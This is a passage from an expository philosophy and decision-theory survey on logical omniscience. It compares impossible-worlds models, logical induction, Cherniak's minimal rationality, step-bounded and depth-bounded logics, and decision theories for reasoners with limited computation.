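Stalnaker thought much of the problem concerned access to information that an agent already has. Schwarz takes up this idea and would like a model that doesn't make all of an agent's information instantly available, but also doesn't depend on the details of how her mind works. For example, it shouldn't assume that she stores information as sentences, as the listing approach suggests she does. Schwarz isn't sure such a model is possible.

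Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, considers all four repairs inadequate. Thomason thinks logicians need a theory of what an agent can readily infer from her evidence. Specifying her algorithm doesn't provide one, because an algorithm that guesses two primes at random can, with luck, factor a huge number in one step, even though she can't readily infer the factors. Thomason would keep the possible-worlds model, despite its known faults, until someone finds a better one.

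### Plausible worlds as impossible worlds

Logical induction also relies on impossible worlds, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "plausible worlds". These need only fit what has been deduced so far by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that other writers usually reserve the word "world" for consistent assignments of true and false.

If the process has listed "83 × 97 = 8,051" but nothing else about 8,051, some plausible worlds make both that sentence and "8,051 is prime" true, which is logically impossible. This can happen because "8,051 is prime" begins with "every" when written out in full, as "every pair of whole numbers above 1 has a product other than 8,051". The difficulty about looking closely at an impossible world does not arise here, because these worlds are only lists of truth values and contain no numbers to multiply.

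No plausible world makes both A and not-A true, whereas the impossible worlds in Halpern and Pucella's general model can. Impossible-worlds models use their worlds to determine what the agent knows and how confident she is, while logical induction uses plausible worlds only to value traders' holdings. It gives them no weights, so the market's prices need not be an average over them. The market can price A and not-A at 90 cents each today, even though each plausible world makes exactly one of them true.

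A logical inductor, however, can't keep those prices forever. The epistemic models don't treat credences of 0.9 in both sentences as worse than credences of 0.6 and 0.4. They describe an agent's state at one moment, whether that state is good or bad. The logical induction criterion evaluates a whole sequence of states and tolerates any single bad one.

Logical induction also leads to informed probabilities for sentences that nobody has proved. In Alice's model, the modeller chose the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose instead that a program quickly writes out a longer number each day, and the question is whether each number is prime. Computers can test this in time polynomial in the number of digits, so provability induction applies. For all large enough n, a logical inductor's price on day n is close to $1 for the correct answer about the nth number.

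Finding factors seems to be much harder than testing for primes. Suppose each number is a product of two large primes, and consider the claim that its smaller factor ends in 1. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. If the last digits of the smaller factors are pseudorandom in the sense that the theorem about digits of pi requires, the price of this claim approaches 25 cents.

Epistemic logic has the advantage over logical induction when several agents reason about one another. It gives each agent a separate knowledge operator, so a modeller can write "Alice knows that Eve doesn't know what the message says", and researchers use such sentences to analyse security protocols, networks of computers and games. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors could replace omniscient agents in game theory and economics, but they don't work out how inductors with different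 private information would reason about each other. An inductor can price claims about another program's prices, because these are claims about a computation, but their theorems about self-knowledge and trust cover only an inductor's beliefs about its own prices.

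## Minimal rationality and inference in a bounded number of steps

Epistemic logicians describe which consequences an agent has missed, but most of their models leave out the effort of finding them. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak started from that effort, and in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) he asked how much reasoning a creature with limited time and memory must do to have beliefs at all. Later writers turned the same concern into formal theories that count the steps in a proof or measure its difficulty in some other way.

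### Some inferences but not all

Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful in light of her beliefs and desires. He uses a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and his opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly. If having beliefs required no reasoning, he could not have predicted her actions from her beliefs. If it required perfect reasoning, no human would have any beliefs, and he would have had nothing to base a prediction on.

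Suppose we say that someone who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. Cherniak thinks that she doesn't really have these beliefs if she never draws conclusions from beliefs like them, even to save her life. Someone who only ever derived "p and p" from p wouldn't really believe p either, because those inferences are useless. But a single lapse doesn't rule out belief. A mathematician who has proved p, and earlier "if p then q", still believes p even if she hasn't yet noticed that q is the missing step in another proof.

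Cherniak sets a higher standard for being rational than for having beliefs. A rational person makes every inference that is sound, feasible for her and apparently useful. In a longer version of the dam example, Nora believes that it is raining, that the river will rise if it rains, that the dam will break if the river rises, and that her camp will flood if the dam breaks. She could infer that the camp will flood by using modus ponens three times, but she doesn't. By Cherniak's standards, she has all four beliefs but has reasoned badly, because the proof was easy and her life depended on it.

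The philosopher Anthony Appiah worried that Cherniak's lower standard is too weak to describe an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of someone who removes inconsistencies from her beliefs only on Tuesdays. She meets Cherniak's condition of removing some inconsistencies, but her reasoning is clearly flawed. Cherniak's theory of which inferences are feasible partly answers this worry.

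### Which inferences are feasible

Cherniak thinks that everyone who predicts other people's behaviour relies on a rough ranking of inferences by difficulty. For example, it is easy to infer "if not q then not p" from "if p then q". It is harder to see that "there is someone such that, if she signs, everyone gets paid" entails "if everyone signs, everyone gets paid", so we expect people to make this inference less reliably.

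Memory also affects the ranking. Someone who is thinking both that practising the trumpet will anger her landlord and that she is practising it now can hardly fail to conclude that she will anger him. If she has stored the two beliefs separately and recalls only one, missing the conclusion is a smaller failure. Hacking's man who hadn't put two things together would be in this position. Nora's mistake is therefore worse if she had all four beliefs in mind at once.

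The ranking depends on the psychology of the reasoner, so it may differ for other creatures. Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences*, also from 1981, argues that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that there is no particular inference that every agent must be able to make. Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* argues instead that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities.

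Eells wanted to separate simple logical facts from complicated ones but did not say how to measure complexity. Cherniak leaves that measurement to psychologists, so his standard is hard to apply until they have done it.

### The cost of perfect logic

Cherniak also uses results from computer science to argue that no physical reasoner can be perfectly logical. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), he points out that a perfect logician would have to determine whether any given sentence of first-order logic follows from any set of premises. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

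Even checking whether beliefs are consistent under the rules for "and", "or" and "not" can take too much computation. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, it could check fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10^41 lines, and Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind contains three million items.

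This calculation applies only to truth tables. Other methods are much faster on many formulas, but no known method is fast on all of them. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that a polynomial-time method for recognising tautologies would give polynomial-time methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

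Economists often defend perfect rationality as an idealisation, like the assumption in physics that gas molecules are perfectly elastic points. Cherniak thinks that in many situations a better comparison is with phlogiston, the substance chemists once wrongly thought burning things released. A person isn't even likely to choose the best action when finding it requires solving a hard mathematical problem.

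Parikh objects that computational complexity concerns infinite families of questions and can't explain why someone doesn't know the answer to one particular question. The example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and can prove it in one line, and if it is false, a single even number refutes it. Either way, a person doesn't have to do a hard computation to reach the answer.

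This seems right about individual questions, but it doesn't undermine Cherniak's main conclusion. If no feasible method answers all questions of some kind correctly, no finite reasoner can meet a standard that requires all the answers. But this doesn't excuse any particular mistake, including Nora's.

### Consequences that are not worth drawing

Even if drawing conclusions were easy, a sensible person would not draw most of them. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that filling one's memory with as many consequences as possible would be a terrible waste of time and would leave no room for anything else. This argument applies only to explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores in memory. She can also believe implicitly that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003 and so on, because she would see at once that these follow from what she explicitly believes.

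Harman also distinguishes reasoning from proof. In modus ponens, p and "if p then q" together imply q, but it doesn't follow that someone who believes both premises should come to believe q. If q is absurd, she may do better to give up one of the premises. If Nora can see from her tent that the river is low and falling, the right response to her three-step proof may be to doubt that it is raining in the hills.

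If a person finds a contradiction in her beliefs but can't see how to resolve it and has no time to work on it, Harman thinks she may have to live with it and try to keep it isolated from her other beliefs.

Harman thinks that finite creatures can rarely avoid these problems by using credences instead of beliefs, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. Assigning a probability to every combination of truth values for just 30 logically independent sentences takes over a billion numbers.

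Harman's argument about clutter doesn't help Nora either, since the flooding of her camp is not trivial. The argument shows that a theory of rationality needs to consider how useful a conclusion is as well as how hard it is to reach.

### Why trivial steps add up to all of logic

Skipper and Bjerring's collapse argument shows that an impossible-worlds model brings back full omniscience if it uses only worlds that obey every trivial inference, for the reason Dogramaci gave about simple inferences. This restriction would otherwise be a natural compromise, since it would require agents to accept trivial consequences but let them miss difficult ones.

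Suppose that A entails B, but that in some world A is true and B isn't. Any proof that leads from A to B by trivial steps must have a first line that isn't true in this world. All the lines before it are true, so the trivial inference that leads to it fails in this world. Therefore, if every trivial inference holds in a world, every logical entailment holds there too.

The vagueness of "trivial" does not help the compromise, because it doesn't matter exactly which inferences count as trivial as long as chains of them reach every logical consequence.

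### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring accept this result and put no logical requirements on the worlds. Instead, they describe how an agent's credences can change when she reasons. They choose a set R of inference rules and define a limited kind of entailment:

*A set of sentences n-entails a sentence A if A can be inferred from the set with at most n uses of the rules in R.*

Suppose R contains only the rule that lets us infer either half of a conjunction. Then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", which 1-entails A. But the first sentence doesn't 1-entail A, because getting there takes two steps. Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment isn't transitive, which is why requiring agents to be able to take n steps doesn't require them to be able to take arbitrarily many.

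As in Halpern and Pucella's general model, an agent's credences come from weights on worlds, and an impossible world can contain any sentences. When the agent reasons for n steps, she may add to each impossible world sentences that are n-entailed by those already in it, and each world keeps its weight.

Suppose Nora is certain of her three conditionals but only 70% confident that it is raining. She gives 0.7 to a world that contains the conditionals and "it is raining", and 0.3 to one that contains the conditionals and "it is not raining". At first neither world contains anything about whether the river will rise. If she applies modus ponens repeatedly in the first world, her credences change as follows:

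| Steps taken | The river will rise | The dam will break | The camp will flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

(The zeros in the table don't mean that she thinks the camp is safe. Her credence that it won't flood is also 0, because she hasn't considered the matter.)

Skipper and Bjerring prove in general that if A n-entails B and the agent's credence in A is x, some reasoning of at most n steps will bring her credence in B to at least x. If a sentence has an n-step proof from no premises, she can likewise become certain of it. A similar bound holds for several uncertain premises. If Nora were 90% confident of each of her four premises separately, the worlds missing at least one of them would have a total weight of at most 0.4, so after three steps she could be at least 60% confident that the camp will flood.

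The number n limits the length of each chain of reasoning but not the number of chains. An agent with n = 1 can draw a million one-step conclusions at once, which is the clutter Harman warned about. Solaki extends a similar step-by-step logic to track the resources that reasoning uses.

Reasoning in this framework also only adds sentences to worlds. Suppose Nora starts out certain that the camp won't flood. After the three steps, her credence that it will flood is 0.7, but her credence that it won't is still 1. Harman would expect her to reconsider something. Skipper and Bjerring's rules let her notice the conflict but don't lower any of the credences that led to it.

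Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raised a different objection, that the theory describes what agents can infer but not what they should. If n is at least 3, Nora could have concluded that the camp would flood, but the theory doesn't imply that she was irrational not to. Skipper and Bjerring can write "after any n steps of reasoning, her credence is x", but this is true only if her credence is already x, because taking no steps is always an option.

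They reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, the theory at least shows what rationality doesn't require of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which inferences people ought to make, because making every inference within reach would clutter a person's mind. They compare this with gathering evidence, where nobody expects a formal theory to specify which available facts a person should look up.

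That is a reasonable division of labour, but Nora's case shows that the remaining question matters. Cherniak's requirement of apparent usefulness would answer it, as would Pettigrew's comparison of the expected benefit of reasoning with its cost, and either could be added to a count of steps. But the agent can't work out beforehand how useful every inference would be, because that would itself take inferences. Cherniak suggests that mostly unconscious habits, some learned and some evolved, select which inferences to make.

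### Records of proofs and nested suppositions

In 2006 Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test of omniscience based on proof length. A system of epistemic logic passes if, whenever it proves that an agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of that knowledge claim. In the usual systems, "Alice knows F" is hardly longer than F, so F would need a short proof for the system to pass.

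Some tautologies probably have no short proofs. In *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus*, Reckhow (1975) explains that a proof system with short proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if the class NP is closed under complement. Closure would mean that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short, easily checked proofs, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP is closed in this way. If doubts of this kind are correct, the usual systems of epistemic logic fail the test.

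Artemov and Kuznets show that justification logics pass this test. In these logics, a knowledge claim includes a record of the reasons for it. Let r be Nora's reason for believing that it is raining, and let a, b and c be her reasons for the three conditionals, in order. Then a·r is a reason to believe that the river will rise, and c·(b·(a·r)) is a reason to believe that the camp will flood. Each dot stands for one use of modus ponens. Longer proofs need longer records, so a short knowledge claim can't depend on a very long proof.

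The logic treats c·(b·(a·r)) as a reason for the conclusion whether or not Nora has constructed it. It therefore shows that she had the materials for a short justification, but not that she used them or should have used them. Parikh's objection applies here too, since a polynomial limit is meaningful only for infinitely many knowledge claims.

Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues measure a proof's difficulty by how deeply it nests suppositions. Suppose Nora knows that it is raining or that snow is melting, and that either would make the river rise. To conclude that the river will rise, she can first suppose that it is raining and then suppose that it isn't, in which case snow must be melting. The river rises either way. This proof has depth 1 because it uses one pair of suppositions, that a sentence is true and that it is false. A proof has depth 0 if it uses only information the reasoner already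 has, and depth 2 if it needs a second pair of suppositions inside the first.

For each fixed depth, a computer can determine in polynomial time what follows at that depth. As the depth increases, the consequences eventually include everything that follows by "and", "or" and "not". Agents at depth 0 can accept every depth-0 consequence without becoming omniscient, because their rules can't reach every logical consequence without suppositions. The collapse argument therefore doesn't apply to them.

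Nora's original proof is a chain of modus ponens with no suppositions, so it has depth 0. On this theory, she therefore already has the information that the camp will flood, and she would still have it if the chain were a thousand steps long. The theory explains well why reasoning by cases is hard, but not how people get lost in long, straightforward proofs.

Paolo Baldi, D'Agostino and Hykel Hosni have used these logics to define limited forms of probability, which give lower and upper bounds on the support for each sentence. Suppose 60% of the weight of Nora's evidence supports "it is raining or snow is melting" and the rest supports neither, while she is certain that either would make the river rise. At depth 0 the bounds on "the river will rise" are 0 and 1, and at depth 1 the lower bound increases to 0.6. More reasoning narrows the range, and under suitable conditions the bounds approach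 ordinary probabilities.

### Limiting the agent or limiting the critics

Logical induction limits the computing time of the traders who look for mistakes, whereas Cherniak and his successors limit the reasoner's own work.

The two approaches therefore treat Nora very differently. Once the deductive process has listed her four premises, "the camp will flood" is true in every plausible world, however long the chain of modus ponens. A logical inductor can't keep the price of that sentence at 50 cents forever, but it can keep it there until after the flood. The logical induction criterion allows Nora to miss this conclusion, and every other three-step proof, for the rest of her life.

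The logical induction criterion is stricter about an endless series of such mistakes. Suppose an efficient program writes out a new three-step problem every day, with premises the reasoner accepts. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price for the conclusion of problem n on day n approaches $1. A reasoner who gave every conclusion a credence of one half forever would violate the criterion. Because the criterion applies only to infinite series, it avoids Parikh's objection about single questions, but it also doesn't apply to Nora's night at the camp.

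Theories that count steps have the opposite weakness. They can describe what Nora could have worked out before going to bed, but offer little guidance on questions she couldn't have settled. If n steps are far too few for her to calculate a late digit of pi, Skipper and Bjerring's framework lets her give a weight of 0.99 to worlds where the digit is 7, and no reasoning within her limit has to change that. Cherniak doesn't require her to infer the digit, but doesn't say how confident she should be in the meantime. The depth-bounded theory can leave the bounds at 0 and 1. A logical inductor's credence in such claims approaches 1/10 if the digits are pseudorandom in the required sense.

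## Decision theory without logical omniscience

Suppose someone can win $10 by naming a remote digit of pi. A guess is worth about $1 to her, because she gives each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10. Computing the digit would guarantee her the $10, so she should compute it if that costs less than $9 and otherwise guess. This advice doesn't follow from ordinary decision theory, which treats her as already certain of the digit. In 1967 Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking," or whether that would "entail paradox." He suspected that it would but could not demonstrate it. Hacking thought the problem was entirely general.

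### Deciding how long to decide

According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), I. J. Good distinguished in 1971 between perfect rationality, which he called type I, and type II rationality, which takes into account the resources that thinking uses.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later extended game theory to account for this computation. In their games, each player chooses a program to play for her, and her payoff depends on the program's complexity as well as the result. In the usual equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random. But if choosing at random lowers a player's payoff slightly more than using a fixed move does, neither player should do it, because some fixed move gets at least as good a result on average against any opponent. If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching, so the game has no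 equilibrium.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) object that Halpern and Pass still have agents use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, even though obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation. Choosing a program also takes thought, which Halpern and Pass's model doesn't count.

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) had already examined the regress this leads to. In one example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She could first test the number with a calculator, but she may not know whether the calculator can handle it. She could look for a book of algorithms to help her choose a method, but she may not know whether the search is worth the effort. Each way of reducing her uncertainty adds another option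 she may be uncertain about.

Lipman looks for a point at which this process stops. Level 0 contains the agent's actions, level 1 adds the ways of choosing among them, level 2 adds the ways of choosing among those, and so on. Combining all the finite levels is not enough in general, because a procedure could run a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end, and it would not belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction with the transfinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. If no single computation reveals too much at once, the construction eventually reaches a set of options that includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. The modeller can then assume that the agent picks whichever option looks best to her.

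Only the modeller has to work through these levels. The result shows that we can consistently describe a limited reasoner as choosing the best way to think, which partly answers Savage's question. But Lipman's proof doesn't construct the set of options, and it takes the agent's impressions of them as given. It therefore gives her no guidance on whether to compute the digit of pi, and implies only that she will do so if that seems best to her.

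Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure. Rathke's *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) proves another limit on self-knowledge. Let Ω be the set of all states and K(E) the set of states in which the agent knows E. Let M be the set of states outside K(Ω), which Rathke interprets as those where the agent lacks some knowledge. What she knows is true, so K(M) lies inside M. She also knows the consequences of what she knows, and M is part of Ω, so K(M) lies inside K(Ω). M and K(Ω) don't overlap, so K(M) is empty. The agent may discover that she used to lack some knowledge, but in this technical sense she can't know that she lacks some now. The proof assumes that she has already drawn every consequence of what she knows and that thinking takes no effort, so it doesn't help with Savage's question.

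Stuart Russell and co-authors avoid the regress by judging programs instead of decisions. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program in some limited class would do better. This moves the problem of deciding how to decide from the agent to its designer. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that designing such a program is generally hard.

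### Preferences that reveal impossible worlds

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, infers from an agent's choices which logical consequences she has missed. Suppose she can take $100 or a box. She reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not a 1, this description entails that the box contains $200, and standard theory predicts that she will take the box.

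Lipman objects to adding impossible states in which the box is empty and applying Savage's theory as usual, for three reasons. First, Savage's theory has the agent compare every possible bet on the states, so adding states gives a limited reasoner far more to compare. Second, the modeller would have to justify some peculiar states, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, the theory assumes that the agent has sensible preferences given any information about the states, even that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

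Lipman instead starts with only the logically possible states and the agent's preferences after each consistent set of information she might receive. These are her preferences after whatever thinking she actually does. Let D be the description on the blackboard, and suppose she chooses as follows:

| What she learns | What logic says the box contains | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| D | $200 | The $100 |
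| D and "the box contains $200" | $200 | The box |

The two sets of information are logically equivalent, so no theory based only on possible states can explain her different choices. Lipman's method adds an impossible world where D is true but "the box contains $200" is not. Suppose that, given D, she assigns this world probability 0.6 and treats the box as empty there. The box is then worth 0.4 × $200 = $80 to her, so she prefers the $100.

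This method doesn't work for every agent. Lipman counts one set of information as at least as informative to her as another if adding the second to the first would make no difference to her preferences. Her responses must then satisfy two conditions:

1. If I is at least as informative as J, and J is at least as informative as K, then I is at least as informative as K.
2. I is at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in J.

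Lipman proves that a suitable set of possible and impossible worlds exists if and only if both conditions hold. If a utility function can also represent the agent's preferences after each set of information, then, under a mild technical assumption, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility over the larger set of worlds. The regress does not arise, because the calculation only describes her choices and she doesn't have to carry it out.

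But the first condition excludes anyone with a fixed amount of time to think. In one minute, Nora might be able to infer from the rain that the river is rising, or from the rising river that the dam has broken, but not from the rain that the dam has broken. The theory therefore can't represent a limit like hers, where thinking uses up scarce time. The second condition excludes someone who would learn two facts from a long document without connecting them, but would connect them immediately if told only those two.

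In other ways the theory is very permissive. Someone who recognises no logical equivalences satisfies both conditions. A person who thinks each digit equally likely would value the box at $180 and take it, but the theory also allows the agent to assign a probability of 0.6 to the box being empty. It doesn't restrict what she thinks an option would pay in an impossible world either. Lipman leaves such restrictions to later work, along with a way to infer the cost of computation from how her worlds change when more is at stake.

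The theory is more useful for explaining behaviour. For example, Lipman suggests applying it to contracts. A contract that insures someone fully in every possible state may still look risky to her if she hasn't worked out what its clauses imply, so she may prefer a simpler one.

Enriqueta Aragones, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler described a related kind of ignorance in 2005. A person may know every entry in a table of data and still be surprised when someone points out a pattern in it. The four called learning of this kind fact-free learning. They studied how hard it is to find a small set of variables that predicts another variable well in a linear regression. With 100 variables to choose from, there are more than 75 million sets of five. They proved that no polynomial-time method can solve the problem in general unless P = NP, although a proposed set is easy to check.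 Two people with the same data can therefore disagree because they have noticed different patterns, and one can change the other's mind without telling her any new facts.

### Fragmented minds

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) want a decision theory that judges people by everyday standards. In their example, Moriarty gives Watson a hard logic problem and threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He would obviously be reasonable to look. But according to standard theory, he is already certain of the answer, so looking would waste effort.

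If Watson's credences didn't have to obey the laws of probability, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that requiring his credences to respect only obvious entailments doesn't work either, because chains of obvious entailments lead to unobvious ones, as in Skipper and Bjerring's collapse argument.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give up the assumption that a person has a single set of credences. Imagine someone trying to complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. She can spell "dreamt", and if asked whether it ends in MT she would say yes, but she can't think of it now. They represent her with an access table, which lists a coherent probability function for each kind of situation. The function for situations where "dreamt" has come up gives a high probability to the correct spelling, but the one for her present situation does not.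 She chooses rationally if she maximises expected utility according to the function for the situation she is in.

Each function is defined over possible worlds, so an agent can be uncertain about logic only by being uncertain whether particular sentences express truths. In each situation, she must be sure that "and", "or" and "not" work properly when applied to the sentences she is attending to. She reasons by turning her attention to other sentences, and updates the whole table on whatever becomes obvious.

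In another example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The first part amounts to S and the last to W, while the middle part denies that both are true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. Suppose Watson doesn't see this and gives it a credence of 0.2. Accepting the bet at once has an expected profit of £15. If he works out the answer first, his expected profit rises to £19, because he will keep his £5 if the sentence is false. He should therefore think about it if the effort costs him less than £4. As he attends to one part after another, the sentence's probability falls to zero throughout his table, and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo also treat the choice of which part to consider next as a decision that should maximise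 expected utility. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, and say that at some point a person must choose without weighing whether to think further.

Even this limited requirement can be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a poker player gives the next card a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. If she is attending to both possibilities, the requirement means she must give "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52, though we would usually forgive her for not doing the sum. Elga and Rayo reply that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy for a concise definition.

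Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that omniscience returns within each row of the table. Suppose a student has in mind some premises and the general rule that whenever "A" and "if A then B" are true, "B" is true. In every world she leaves open, the premises are true and the rule holds, so everything that follows from the premises by the rule is also true. She must therefore be certain of all of it, however long the proof.

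Elga and Rayo could reply that her knowledge is more scattered, with premises and rules in different rows. But if it is scattered widely enough to prevent the problem, she may miss obvious inferences too. They could also deny that anyone has the general rule in mind, but Bjerring and Tang point out that first-year logic students learn such rules. Limiting what she attends to doesn't seem to help either. If she is attending to A, B and "A and B", it is hard to see why she wouldn't also attend to "B and (A and B)".

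The objection seems right about the student. Elga and Rayo's formal requirement covers only the sentences a person is attending to, so it does not by itself produce omniscience. But their model cannot satisfactorily represent someone who knows a general rule and has trouble applying it many times.

Schwarz also finds fragmentation too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. Schwarz is dissatisfied with impossible worlds too, because a chess player who overlooks a checkmate doesn't seem to be imagining a situation in which the opponent's bishop can't move.

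Schwarz thinks the player has the information but fails to retrieve it in the format needed, perhaps because converting it is too hard or because the memory is poorly indexed. This account seems to describe the crossword solver well, but it doesn't yet include a rule for how long she should keep searching.

### Choosing with a logical inductor

A logical inductor can learn to give a remote digit of pi a sensible probability, which Lipman's conditions and Elga and Rayo's tables don't require. But it isn't designed to make choices, and its algorithm can't devote extra computation to a digit when money depends on it. Critch and Krueger add that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

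Oesterheld and colleagues report that it doesn't work for an agent to use the inductor's prices to estimate the payoff of each action, given that the agent takes it, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. They credit a 2017 post by Scott Garrabrant with pointing out the reason, which concerns the actions that the agent doesn't take.

Suppose one button pays 50 cents and another pays 60 cents, but the early prices imply that the second would pay nothing. The agent therefore presses the first button every time, and the price of "the agent presses the second button" falls towards zero. The agent divides by that price to estimate what the second button would pay, so the estimate can stay wrong forever. Traders who know better can't correct it, because bets on what the second button would pay are called off whenever the agent doesn't press it.

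Pressing buttons at random from time to time would solve this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require people to act at random.

### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues instead replace the prices of sentences with estimates of rewards. Each day, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for its choice and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not choose. Hypotheses take the place of traders. They are efficient programs that recommend an option each day and promise a certain reward for it.

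An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested its recommendations and found that they don't deliver. On the days tested, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

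The algorithm that meets these conditions holds an auction each day. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, but can't bid more money than they have. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the promised reward as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose that each day the agent can take either 40 cents or a bet on a new binary digit of pi, which pays $1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Assume the digits are too far out to compute and no efficient program can predict them. One hypothesis promises 90 cents for taking the bet, a second promises 49 cents for taking the bet, and a third promises 40 cents for taking the fixed sum. The first hypothesis wins at the start but loses an average of 40 cents per win, so a starting budget of $4 lasts only about ten wins. The second then outbids the third and gains about a cent a day on average,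 so the agent learns to take the bet. If the fixed sum were 60 cents, the agent would learn to take that instead.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each day. Its allowances add up to infinity, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per day shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses almost nothing from these tests on average in the long run.

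Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can always find an option with a guaranteed payoff, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those guarantees. The same bound holds for the average payoffs of options whose payoffs are unpredictable in a suitable sense, such as those determined by the digits of pi, if no efficient program can predict them. The algorithm needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, just as a logical inductor must compute for longer than its traders.

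The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and another pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose and would then have a reason to choose the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents, because it finds that the second option pays nothing whenever it chooses that option.

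When two of these agents play each other, the theory determines much less about how they will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the present round. Other pairs that meet the same criterion can end up defecting almost all the time.

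Lipman's conditions let the agent refuse the box forever, but this criterion does not if she is offered such a box every day, each depending on a new unpredictable digit. The boxes pay $180 on average, so a hypothesis that promises $179 for taking the box would be borne out on average. (The amounts can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) If she always took the $100, she would have to keep rejecting this hypothesis without a bad record to justify it, which the criterion forbids. Like the logical induction criterion, though, this one can't rule out a single refusal. The theory also assigns no probabilities to sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could require something like a logical inductor's coherence.

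The theory can give a limited answer to Savage's question if we treat computing as part of an option. Suppose the agent can win $10 each day by naming a new remote digit of pi, and can either guess or pay for the computation first. If the computation costs $3, paying for it guarantees $7, so the agent's average profit must reach at least $7 in the long run. If it costs $9.50, paying guarantees only 50 cents, while guessing earns $1 on average, so the agent must learn, without already knowing the digits, to guess almost every time. But these profits don't account for the computation needed to run the auction, and the theory sets no deadline for learning when to stop paying.

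## How mathematicians give odds on unproved statements

Anyone deciding whether to run a computation needs some idea of its likely result. Mathematicians face the same problem when they choose a conjecture to work on, and they often call a conjecture likely or doubtful long before anyone has a proof. Their reasons include analogies, consequences of the conjecture that they have checked, and calculations that treat fixed numbers as if they were random.

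### Evidence short of proof

George Pólya collected patterns of such reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In the basic pattern, a conjecture A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. Since A implies B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B).

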